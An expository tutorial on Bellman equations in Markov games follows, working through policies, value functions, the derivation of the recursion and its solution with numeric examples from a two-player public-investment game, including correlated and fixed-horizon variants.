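# Bellman equations in Markov games: the value of a state when several players act

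## Markov games, profiles and returns

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a model of several players acting in a shared environment. At each step, all players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each player then receives a reward, and the game moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and all the players' actions. Economists use the model to study competition over time. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, use it for settings with more than one learner.

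The value of a state to a player is the total reward that the player can expect from that state onward. The Bellman equation relates this value to the values of the states that may come next.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), along with a theorem on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Solan and Vieille (2015) call his model the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley assumed that play eventually ends with probability 1. The later paper *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* covers play that goes on forever.

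### What the model contains

A Markov game consists of:

- players, numbered 1 to $n$;
- a finite set of states, a typical one being $s$;
- a finite set of actions for each player. A joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists what all the players do at one step, and $a_{-i}$ is the same list with player $i$ left out;
- a reward function $r_i(s, a)$ for each player $i$, which gives that player's reward when the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$;
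- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$.

"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the joint action.

*Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) gives an example small enough to write out in full. Two players share a public asset that is in poor shape (state 0) or good shape (state 1). Each player either invests (action 1) or does not (action 0). Each player receives a reward of 1 per step in state 1 and loses 1/2 whenever they invest, so $r_i(s, a) = s - \tfrac{1}{2} a_i$. The rewards and transitions in state 0 are as follows.

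| Joint action in state 0 | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Chance that the next state is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | −1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1/2 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1) | −1/2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |

The game stays in state 1 with probability 3/4 whatever the players do, so investing there wastes money. The discount factor is 4/5.

A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning. If the game instead has several players but only one state, it is a repeated game, in which the players face the same table of rewards in every round. The best-known example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more in a given round by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated.

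Readers who move between papers will meet two ways of writing rewards. Some authors write $r_i(s, a)$, as above. Others write $R_i(s, a, s')$ and let the reward depend on where the game lands. To get from the second form to the first, average over the next state:

$$r_i(s, a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, R_i(s, a, s').$$

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a one-player example of the difference between the $R$ and $r$ forms of the reward. A player in the middle cell of a corridor tries to step right. The step succeeds with probability 0.8, and entering the last cell gives a reward of 1. In the $R$ form, the player receives 1 after a successful step and 0 after a failed one. In the $r$ form, the player receives 0.8 either way. The rewards in a single run differ, but the expected total is the same. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht,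 Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) shows that this holds for every policy, so the two forms are interchangeable for anything defined as an expectation.

### Policies and profiles

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of a player choosing each action. Farina (2024) distinguishes three kinds of policy in the lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, based on what those probabilities can depend on.

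A *stationary* policy depends only on the current state. "In state 0 invest with probability 1/2, in state 1 never invest" is one.

A *time-dependent* policy depends on both the state and the time step, such as investing in state 0 during the first nine steps and then stopping. Such policies matter when the game has a known end. If the investment game lasts exactly ten steps, investing at step ten costs 1/2 and brings no benefit, because the benefit would arrive at step eleven. Farina notes that this is why stationary policies are typically not optimal in games of fixed length.

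A *history-dependent* policy may use everything that has happened so far. Tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is an example. A player using it cooperates if the other player cooperated last time and defects if the other defected. The game has only one state, so no stationary policy can react to the other player's last move.

The policies of all players taken together form a profile, written $\pi$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$. In a *product* profile the players randomise independently, and the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual ones:

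$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid s) \times \cdots \times \pi_n(a_n \mid s).$$

If each investor tosses a private coin in state 0, the four joint actions in the table have probability 1/4 each. In a *correlated* profile the players share randomness. Suppose they toss one coin to decide which of them invests. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) have probability 1/2 each, and the other two joint actions never occur. Each player still invests half the time, so watching one player alone can't distinguish the two profiles. Garrido-Merchán describes the difference as $n$ calls to a random number generator versus one. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) write a correlated profile as $\pi(a \mid s)$, meaning that the players share a new random draw at every visit to $s$.

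### Returns and the probability of a trajectory

A trajectory is a record of play: $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2$ and so on, where $a_t$ is the joint action at step $t$. Player $i$'s return on a trajectory is the discounted sum of that player's rewards,

$$G_i = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t).$$

Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the sum stays finite and rewards far in the future contribute little. In the investment game no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, so all the rewards after the first twenty steps together can change a return by less than 0.06. Albrecht and colleagues mention another interpretation of $\gamma$, which connects the model to Shapley's terminating games. Suppose the game stops after every step with probability $1 - \gamma$, which here is 0.2. Play then reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, and the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the expected discounted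 sum in the game that never stops. In games of fixed length, authors often set $\gamma = 1$, since a sum of finitely many rewards cannot diverge.

Some authors, including Farina and colleagues, multiply the return by $1 - \gamma$. In the investment game, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 5 without this factor and 1 with it. The factor doesn't change how policies rank, but it can confuse readers who compare numbers across papers.

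How likely is a given trajectory? Start in $s_0$. The players draw a joint action from the profile, the environment draws a next state from the transition probabilities, and the two draws alternate from then on. For a stationary profile the probability of the first $T$ steps is therefore

$$\Pr(a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T \mid s_0) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

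If the policies use the history, the policy term at step $t$ depends on the whole history up to $t$, and the transition term does not change. Sorin notes in *Classification and Basic Tools* that a starting state and a profile together determine a unique probability distribution over infinite plays, so the expected return is well defined.

Take the product profile in which each player invests with probability 1/2 in state 0 and never in state 1. Consider this stretch of play from state 0: only player 1 invests, the game moves to state 1, nobody invests, and the game stays in state 1. Its probability is

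$$\underbrace{\tfrac14}_{\pi} \times \underbrace{\tfrac13}_{P} \times \underbrace{1}_{\pi} \times \underbrace{\tfrac34}_{P} = \tfrac1{16}.$$

Nobody invests at the third step either, since the game is still in state 1. Over these three steps, player 1 collects $-0.5 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 0.94$ and player 2 collects $0 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44$.

An expected return weights each trajectory's return by the trajectory's probability. That probability is the product above, which has two kinds of factor, so the expectation contains two kinds of average. *Behavioural averaging* runs over the actions that the profile may produce, with weights $\pi(a \mid s)$. *Environmental averaging* runs over the next states that the game may move to, with weights $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The terms follow *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2018), which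 writes the two as separate operations. One step from state 0 involves both. The four joint actions have probability 1/4 each, and they lead to state 1 with probabilities 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so the chance of being in state 1 at the next step is 1/3. The players can change only the behavioural weights, because the rules of the game fix the environmental ones.

### Three values

Fix a stationary profile $\pi$. The *state value* is the return that player $i$ can expect from state $s$ when everyone follows $\pi$:

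$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_i \mid s_0 = s\,\right].$$

The *joint-action value* is the return that player $i$ can expect when the players take joint action $a$ in $s$, whether or not the profile would have produced it, and everyone follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q_i(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_i \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\right].$$

The *own-action value* fixes only player $i$'s first action and averages over what the others do:

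$$q_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; Q_i\big(s, (a_i, a_{-i})\big),$$

where $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ is the probability that the other players, between them, choose $a_{-i}$. Under a product profile this is again a plain conditional expectation, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_i \mid s_0 = s,\ a_{i,0} = a_i\,]$, with $a_{i,0}$ for player $i$'s first action.

Under a correlated profile the two expressions can differ. In the earlier example, a shared coin picks one investor in state 0. If player 1 learns from the coin that it is not their turn to invest, then player 2 certainly invests, and the chance of reaching state 1 is 1/3. If player 1 ignores the coin and decides not to invest, player 2 invests only half the time, and the chance is 1/6. The own-action value $q_i$ describes the second case, as it does in Farina and colleagues, because it is meant to measure what an action is worth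 when the player chooses it unilaterally. Averaging $q_i$ over player $i$'s own policy therefore always gives $V_i$ under a product profile, but need not under a correlated one.

Notation varies widely between authors. Barfuss and colleagues write $Q$ for what is here $q_i$, so it is worth checking which quantity a formula uses before comparing it with another. With five players and ten actions each, $Q_i$ has 100,000 entries per state, while $q_i$ has ten.

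Each player needs a separate value function because each has a separate reward function. In the stretch of play above, the same events were worth 0.94 to the player who paid and 1.44 to the one who did not. A single function is enough only in special cases. If all players receive the same reward, all the $V_i$ are equal, and in a two-player zero-sum game $V_2 = -V_1$.

$V_i$ depends on every player's policy, even in the investment game, where player 1's reward formula does not contain player 2's action. Suppose player 1 never invests. If player 2 never invests either, the game stays in state 0 and $V_1(0) = 0$. Now suppose player 2 invests whenever the game is in state 0. With probability 1/3 the next state is 1, which gives player 1 a reward of 1, discounted to 4/5. Player 1 has no costs, so its later rewards cannot be negative. $V_1(0)$ is therefore at least $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac45 =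 \tfrac4{15}$, or about 0.27, although player 1's policy has not changed. Other players can affect a player's value through the rewards, the transitions, or both. In the single-controller games that Farina and colleagues study, only one player's action affects the transitions, but that player's value still depends on the other players' policies because their actions affect its rewards.

The kind of policy determines what a value depends on. Under a stationary profile, $V_i(s)$ is one number per state, the same at every step. Under a time-dependent profile, it also depends on the time step. If players use the history, two visits to the same state can have different values because the players remember different things, so Albrecht and colleagues define values on histories in their most general model.

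### "Behaviour" in two literatures

In game theory, a player using a *behavioural strategy* randomises separately at each decision point. A player using a *mixed strategy* draws one complete deterministic plan before play begins and follows it throughout. In Markov games as defined here, players remember what they did and what they saw, so every strategy of either kind has a counterpart of the other kind that gives the same probabilities over plays. Sorin cites a 1953 theorem of Harold Kuhn for this result. The stochastic policies of reinforcement learning are behavioural strategies in this sense, although reinforcement learning researchers also use "behaviour" as a technical term with an unrelated meaning.

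In reinforcement learning, the *behaviour policy* is the policy used to collect the data, which may differ from the policy being evaluated or improved. D'Andrea and Light's learners, for example, mix some uniformly random exploration into their play, and the behaviour policy includes that exploration.

Barfuss and colleagues use another term for the whole profile, "behavior profile", on the grounds that "policy" and "strategy" suggest a deliberate choice. Behavioural averaging is named after this term. Its weights come from the profile being evaluated, regardless of which policy gathered the data.

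## A two-player investment game: from the return to the Bellman equation

The state value $V_i(s)$ is an average over infinitely many trajectories, so we can't compute it by listing them. The Bellman equation replaces that average with one linear equation per state. D'Andrea and Light's investment game is small enough to work through this step with numbers.

Player $i$'s reward is $s - \tfrac12 a_i$, the chance of moving from state 0 to state 1 is $(a_1 + a_2)/3$, the chance of staying in state 1 is 3/4, and $\gamma = 4/5$. We evaluate the product profile from the previous section, in which each player invests with probability 1/2 in state 0 and never invests in state 1.

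### Deriving the recursion

Let $G_{i,t}$ be player $i$'s return from step $t$, so that $G_{i,0}$ is the return $G_i$ on the whole trajectory. The derivation has four steps, each with its own assumptions.

**Split the return.** Take out the first reward and factor $\gamma$ out of the rest:

$$G_{i,0} = r_i(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, G_{i,1}.$$

In the stretch of play from the previous section, player 1 collects rewards of −0.5, 1 and 1. The return from step 1 onward is $1 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8$, so the full return is $-0.5 + 0.8 \times 1.8 = 0.94$, as before.

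This step needs bounded rewards and $\gamma < 1$. Rewards in the investment game never exceed 1 in absolute value, so no return exceeds $1/(1-\gamma) = 5$. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) note in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* that bounded rewards make the discounted sum converge absolutely. We can therefore split the sum and take the expectation of each part separately.

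**Condition on the joint action.** The players' first draw produces joint action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. By the law of total expectation, an overall average equals the average of the case-by-case averages, weighted by the probability of each case:

$$V_i(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big( r_i(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_{i,1} \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a\,] \Big).$$

The derivation also holds for a correlated profile, in which the players do not randomise independently, as long as $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each joint action at every visit to $s$.

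**Condition on the next state.** The same law applies to the remaining expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_{i,1} \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a\,] = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_{i,1} \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a, s_1 = s'\,].$$

The weights depend only on $s$ and $a$ because the transitions are Markov. If the asset recovered more easily the longer it had been in poor shape, the weights would depend on that duration as well.

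**Replace the remaining expectation by $V_i(s')$.** The last expectation still mentions the old state and the old joint action. Both can go if three things hold:

- Transitions are Markov, so the environment's later moves depend on the past only through $s_1$.
- Policies depend only on the state, so the players' later choices do too.
- Policies do not change with time, and neither do the rules of the game, so play from $s'$ at step 1 has the same probabilities as play from $s'$ at step 0.

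History-dependent policies violate the second condition, and time-dependent policies violate the third. In either case, two visits to the same state can have different values, so no single number $V_i(s')$ can replace the expectation. We will use the Dec-Tiger game to show what replaces $V_i(s')$ when players have memory.

Putting the four steps together gives the Bellman equation for a fixed profile:

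$$V_i(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i(s') \Big].$$

If the reward depends on the next state, as in $R_i(s, a, s')$, it goes inside the inner sum. With one player, the outer sum runs over that player's actions, and the equation becomes the standard Bellman equation for a Markov decision process.

A state's value can appear on both sides of its Bellman equation. In Garrido-Merchán's corridor, a step right from the middle cell succeeds with probability 0.8. No further rewards follow a success, and a failure leaves the player in the middle cell. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of the middle cell under "always step right" satisfies $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9\,V$, so $V = 0.8/0.82 \approx 0.976$.

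### The equation for joint-action values

The expression in square brackets is the joint-action value $Q_i(s, a)$. Two short equations therefore link the two kinds of value:

$$V_i(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q_i(s,a), \qquad Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i(s').$$

D'Andrea and Light define both functions at once as the solution of this pair. Substituting the right-hand equation into the left-hand one gives the equation for $V_i$ again. Substituting the other way gives an equation for $Q_i$ alone:

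$$Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_i(s',a').$$

The equation for $V_i$ has behavioural averaging on the outside and environmental averaging on the inside, and the equation for $Q_i$ reverses this order. The orders differ because play alternates between the players' draw and the environment's draw. $V_i(s)$ is the expected return just before the players draw, and $Q_i(s, a)$ is the expected return just after they have drawn $a$, before the environment draws.

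The equation for $V_i$ averages over the players' actions in the current state $s$, while the equation for $Q_i$ takes the current joint action as given and averages over their actions in the next state $s'$. This second average must be inside the sum over $s'$ because the profile's weights $\pi(a' \mid s')$ depend on $s'$.

### Working the numbers

Garrido-Merchán evaluates a profile in two stages, first averaging each state's rewards over the profile and then solving the linear equations. The transition probabilities need the same averaging. Let $r_i^\pi(s)$ be player $i$'s average reward in state $s$, and let $P^\pi(s' \mid s)$ be the average transition probabilities. In state 0, each player pays 1/2 half the time, so $r_i^\pi(0) = -\tfrac14$, and the chance of moving to state 1 is 1/3. In state 1, nobody invests, so $r_i^\pi(1) = 1$.

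The two players are in identical positions, so one pair of equations serves both:

$$V(0) = -\tfrac14 + \tfrac45\left[\tfrac13 V(1) + \tfrac23 V(0)\right], \qquad V(1) = 1 + \tfrac45\left[\tfrac34 V(1) + \tfrac14 V(0)\right].$$

The equation for state 1 simplifies to $V(1) = 2.5 + 0.5\,V(0)$. Putting this into the equation for state 0 gives

$$V(0) = 1.25, \qquad V(1) = 3.125.$$

Being in state 1 is thus worth 1.875 more than being in state 0. The joint-action values follow with one more step of arithmetic each. For player 1 in state 0:

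| Joint action | Reward to player 1 | Chance of state 1 | Expected value of next state | $Q_1(0, a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −0.5 | 1/3 | 1.875 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/3 | 1.875 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | 2/3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The last column is the reward plus 0.8 times the expected value of the next state. Each joint action has probability 1/4, and the four values average 1.25, which again equals $V_1(0)$.

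Player 1 gets the same value here whether or not it invests. Investing costs 0.5 now and raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 1/3, which is worth $0.8 \times 1.875 / 3 = 0.5$. Investment by player 2 gives player 1 the same 0.5 benefit at no cost to player 1. In state 1, $Q_1$ is 3.125 if player 1 does not invest and 2.625 if it does, because investment there has no effect on the next state.

The equation for $Q_i$ gives the same numbers without using $V$. For the joint action (1, 1), the game moves to state 1 with probability 2/3, where nobody invests and the joint-action value is 3.125. It stays in state 0 with probability 1/3, where the profile averages over the four values in the table:

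$$-0.5 + 0.8\left[\tfrac23 \times 3.125 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac{1 + 1 + 1.5 + 1.5}{4}\right] = 1.5.$$

### When only one player invests

Now suppose player 1 always invests in state 0, player 2 never does, and neither invests in state 1. Exactly one player invests at each visit to state 0, so the chance of moving to state 1 is still 1/3. Only the average rewards in state 0 change, to −1/2 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. The equations have the same coefficients as before, and in both profiles their solution is $V_i(0) = 2 + 3\,r_i^\pi(0)$.

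| Profile in state 0 | $V_1(0)$ | $V_2(0)$ | $V_1(1)$ | $V_2(1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each invests with probability 1/2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| Only player 1 invests | 0.5 | 2 | 2.75 | 3.5 |

Starting from state 0, the player who pays gets a quarter of what the other player gets. The average over the two players stays at 1.25. The Bellman equation is linear in rewards, so the average of the players' value functions solves the equation for their average reward, which is the same in both profiles. *Robust optimal policies for team Markov games* (Huang, Cao and Wang, 2021) evaluates teams this way, with a single value function for the players' average payoff.

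Would either player rather do something else? D'Andrea and Light solve the equations for general investment probabilities. If neither player invests in state 1, and player $i$ invests in state 0 with probability $x_i$, then investing once instead of not investing changes player 1's return by

$$Q_1\big(0,(1,a_2)\big) - Q_1\big(0,(0,a_2)\big) = \frac{1 - 2x_2}{6 + 4x_1 + 4x_2},$$

whatever player 2 does at that step, provided both return to the profile afterwards. With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ the gain is 0.1, so player 1 does better by paying. The same formula with the players swapped gives −0.1 for player 2, who does better by letting player 1 pay.

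A profile of stationary policies is a *Markov perfect equilibrium* if no player can gain by changing policy in any state. To check that a profile is one, it is enough to consider changes at a single step. The investment game has three such equilibria. In state 0, either only player 1 invests, only player 2 invests, or each invests with probability 1/2. These equilibria are not the best the players could do. If both always invested in state 0, each would get $25/14 \approx 1.79$ from there, but each could then gain 1/14 by skipping one investment.

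For their learning results, D'Andrea and Light rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, replacing $r$ by $(r + \tfrac12)/\tfrac32$. Returns are linear in the rewards, so the extra 1/2 at every step adds $5 \times \tfrac12 = 2.5$ to every return, and the result is then divided by 3/2. In the profile where each player invests with probability 1/2, $V(0)$ becomes 2.5 and $V(1)$ becomes 3.75. The gain from switching actions shrinks by a third, and its sign stays the same.

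### Why the equation has only one solution

The derivation shows that the true value function satisfies the Bellman equation, but not that it is the only function that does. If another function also satisfied it, solving the equations could produce a number unrelated to any return.

Suppose some function $W$ on the states satisfies the equation for player $i$. Collect its values in a vector, do the same with the average rewards, and let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of average transition probabilities, with one row for each current state. The equation becomes $W = r_i^\pi + \gamma P^\pi W$. Now replace the $W$ on the right by the whole right-hand side, and repeat. After $k$ rounds,

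$$W = r_i^\pi + \gamma P^\pi r_i^\pi + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} (P^\pi)^{k-1} r_i^\pi + \gamma^k (P^\pi)^k W.$$

The $(s, s')$ entry of $(P^\pi)^t$ is the probability of being in $s'$ after $t$ steps when starting from $s$. The sum of the first $k$ terms is therefore the expected discounted reward over the first $k$ steps. Each row of $(P^\pi)^k$ is a probability distribution, so each entry of the last term is at most $\gamma^k \max_s |W(s)|$ in absolute value, and the term goes to zero as $k$ grows. The sum converges to the expected return, so $W = V_i$.

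The argument depends on $\gamma < 1$. With $\gamma = 1$, no function $V$ satisfies both of the investment game's equations, because the equation for state 0 would require $V(1) - V(0) = \tfrac34$ and the equation for state 1 would require $V(1) - V(0) = 4$.

### Solving the equations

Moving the unknowns to one side gives $(I - \gamma P^\pi) V_i = r_i^\pi$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and hence

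$$V_i = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} r_i^\pi.$$

The matrix $I - \gamma P^\pi$ always has an inverse. Farina proves this by comparing the entries in each row. The diagonal entry is $1 - \gamma P^\pi(s \mid s)$, and the absolute values of the others add up to $\gamma - \gamma P^\pi(s \mid s)$. The diagonal entry is larger by $1 - \gamma$, and a matrix whose diagonal entry exceeds that sum in every row is invertible. Huang and colleagues instead write the inverse as the infinite sum $I + \gamma P^\pi + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 + \dots$, which converges because $\gamma < 1$. The proof of uniqueness uses the same unrolling.

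For both profiles above,

$$I - \gamma P^\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 7/15 & -4/15 \\ -1/5 & 2/5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1.5 & 3.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of the inverse are discounted visit counts. Starting from state 0, the players spend 3 discounted steps in state 0 and 2 in state 1, out of a total of $1/(1-\gamma) = 5$. Weighting each count by its state's reward and adding gives $3 \times (-\tfrac14) + 2 \times 1 = 1.25$. The matrix is the same for every player, so the same inverse works for all of them and only the reward vector changes.

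We can also use the inverse to find the error in a wrong answer. If we try player 2's values from the one-investor profile, 2 and 3.5, in the profile where each player invests with probability 1/2, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is 1.75 in state 0 and 3.5 in state 1. The mismatch is therefore 0.25 in state 0 and zero in state 1. Multiplying it by the inverse gives the errors in the values, 0.75 and 0.375. In general, the largest error can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest mismatch, so a small mismatch is weaker evidence that the values are accurate when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

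Large games call for a method that avoids inverting a matrix. *Iterative policy evaluation* starts from any guess $V^0$, usually zero, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation:

$$V^{k+1} = r_i^\pi + \gamma P^\pi V^k.$$

Subtracting the true equation from the update shows why the iteration converges. The error after a sweep is $\gamma P^\pi$ times the error before it. Each row of $P^\pi$ averages the errors, and an average cannot exceed the largest error, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. After $k$ sweeps it is at most $\gamma^k$ times its initial value. Albrecht and colleagues present this as a case of the Banach fixed-point theorem, which covers any map that shrinks distances by a constant factor. The largest error over all states is a common measure, and Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*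 because keeping it small guarantees accuracy from every starting state.

For the profile where each player invests with probability 1/2, starting from zero:

| Sweeps $k$ | $V^k(0)$ | $V^k(1)$ | Largest error | Bound $0.8^k \times 3.125$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| 1 | −0.250 | 1.000 | 2.125 | 2.500 |
| 2 | −0.117 | 1.550 | 1.575 | 2.000 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 1.907 | 1.218 | 1.600 |
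| 5 | 0.494 | 2.361 | 0.764 | 1.024 |
| 10 | 1.001 | 2.876 | 0.249 | 0.336 |
| 20 | 1.223 | 3.098 | 0.027 | 0.036 |

When the iteration starts from zero, $V^k$ is the expected return over the first $k$ steps. State 0 has a negative value for the first two sweeps because the players pay for an investment before they benefit from it.

The bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 26 sweeps, and the actual error falls below 0.01 after 25. Convergence is slower when the discount factor is closer to 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound guarantees that the error shrinks by the same factor only after 572 sweeps.

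### What the computation costs

For each player, the system has one unknown per state, however many players there are. According to Albrecht and colleagues, solving it by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, takes computation proportional to the cube of the number of states. Once the averages have been computed, a sweep of iterative evaluation takes computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of states.

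With many players, most of the computation goes into those averages. If $n$ players have $k$ actions each, every state has $k^n$ joint actions, each with a reward and a set of transition probabilities. Ten players with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions in every state.

The number of joint actions also affects learning. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, study players who must learn from repeated play without knowing the rules. Algorithms that estimate the whole game, or a table of joint-action values, need more rounds of play as the number of joint actions grows. In their algorithm, each player learns only state values. It finds an approximate *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a looser kind of equilibrium that allows shared randomness. The number of rounds it needs grows with the size of the largest action set of any one player.

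Some games have a structure that makes the sum over joint actions unnecessary. In the investment game, the chance of reaching state 1 is proportional to the number of investors, so its average depends only on the expected number of investors. Each player's reward depends only on that player's own action. A ten-player version with these two properties would have 1,024 joint actions in state 0, but ten investment probabilities would be enough to evaluate any profile.

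### Games of fixed length

If the game lasts exactly $H$ steps, the value of a state depends on how many steps remain. Values then carry a time index, and so may the policies:

$$V_{i,t}(s) = \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\Big[\, r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{i,t+1}(s') \Big], \qquad V_{i,H}(s) = 0.$$

The derivation is the same except in its last step, where the remaining expectation becomes $V_{i,t+1}(s')$ instead of $V_i(s')$. Policies may now change over time, and $\gamma$ may equal 1. No value appears on both sides of an equation, so there is no system of equations to solve. We compute the values backwards from the end, where they are all zero.

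*Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) writes the two averages in this recursion as separate operators. One averages a value function over next states, and the other averages joint-action values over the profile. Farina uses the same backward pass to find an equilibrium. At each step and state, he solves a one-shot game whose payoffs are the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, whereas evaluation averages those payoffs over a given profile.

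The example is a three-step investment game with $\gamma = 1$. Each player invests with probability 1/2 in state 0 at steps 0 and 1, and nobody invests at step 2 or in state 1.

| Step $t$ | $V_t(0)$ | $V_t(1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the game is over) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 7/4 |
| 0 | 7/18 | 7/3 |

State 0 has a different value at each of the first three steps. If the players kept investing with probability 1/2 at step 2, the value of state 0 at the start would fall from 0.389 to 0.257, because an investment at the last step cannot pay off.

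When the profile does not change with time, the backward pass performs the same calculation as iterative evaluation from zero, so $V_{i,H-k} = V^k$ if both use the same discount factor. The iteration table therefore also lists the values of games of different lengths. For example, a discounted investment game that lasts ten steps is worth 1.001 to each player from state 0.

### Summing over histories

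The previous section defined the expected return as a probability-weighted sum over trajectories. Albrecht and colleagues give both this definition and a recursive one for general games, and explain why they agree. The sum follows every path through a tree that branches at each draw, while the recursion goes through the same tree one branching point at a time.

The last two steps of the three-step game are short enough to check. Starting in state 0 at step 1, there are seven possible histories:

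| Joint action at step 1 | State at step 2 | Probability | Return to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/12 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/6 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1/12 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1/12 | −0.5 |

The products in the last two columns add up to 1/12. The recursion gives the same value in one line, $-\tfrac14 + \tfrac13 \times 1 = \tfrac1{12}$.

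The recursion takes far less computation than summing over histories. Each step has four joint actions and two possible next states, so a 20-step game can have up to $8^{20}$ histories, about $10^{18}$. The recursion computes eight terms for each of two states at each of 20 steps, or 320 terms in total. It needs so few because, when policies depend only on the state and the step, all histories that reach the same state at the same step have the same expected future return, which the recursion computes once. If the players' actions also depend on earlier events, these expected returns can differ, and the recursion then has to run over histories.

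## The investment game with a shared coin: one draw for all of play or a new draw at every state

The Bellman equation holds for players who share randomness, as long as they make a new draw at every visit to a state. Albrecht and colleagues note that definitions of correlated equilibrium for games with several steps differ on when the draw happens. Under some definitions, players receive recommended actions at each decision point, while under others they receive entire policies once, at the start. The investment game shows how much this timing affects values.

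### A new toss at every visit

Suppose the players toss one shared coin at every visit to state 0. Both invest on heads and neither invests on tails, and nobody invests in state 1. The average reward in state 0 is −1/4, and the chance of moving to state 1 is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$. Both numbers are the same as with private coins, so the Bellman equations are the same and $V(0)$ is again 1.25. $V(0)$ is also 1.25 if the shared coin decides which of the two players invests.

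Correlation has no effect here because the average rewards and transitions depend only on how often each player invests. D'Andrea and Light prove that every stationary correlated profile in this game has the same values as the product profile with the same individual probabilities.

A shared signal can raise both players' expected payoffs in the one-shot game of Chicken, where two drivers on a collision course each choose to stay or leave. In Albrecht and colleagues' version, both get 0 if both stay and 6 if both leave. If only one stays, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If each driver independently stays with probability 1/3, each expects 4.67. If a shared signal instead picks (leave, leave), (stay, leave) or (leave, stay) with probability 1/3 each, each driver still stays with probability 1/3, but they never crash, and each expects 5.

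Correlation can also act through the transitions. Change one rule of the investment game, so that the game moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability 2/3 if both players invest and never otherwise. Each player still invests half the time. If $m$ is the probability that both invest at the same visit, the Bellman equations give

$$V(0) = \frac{80m - 15}{16m + 12}.$$

Private coins have $m = \tfrac14$ and give a value of 0.3125. A shared coin that picks both players or neither has $m = \tfrac12$ and gives 1.25. A shared coin that picks a single investor has $m = 0$ and gives −1.25, because the players keep paying for investments that can't succeed.

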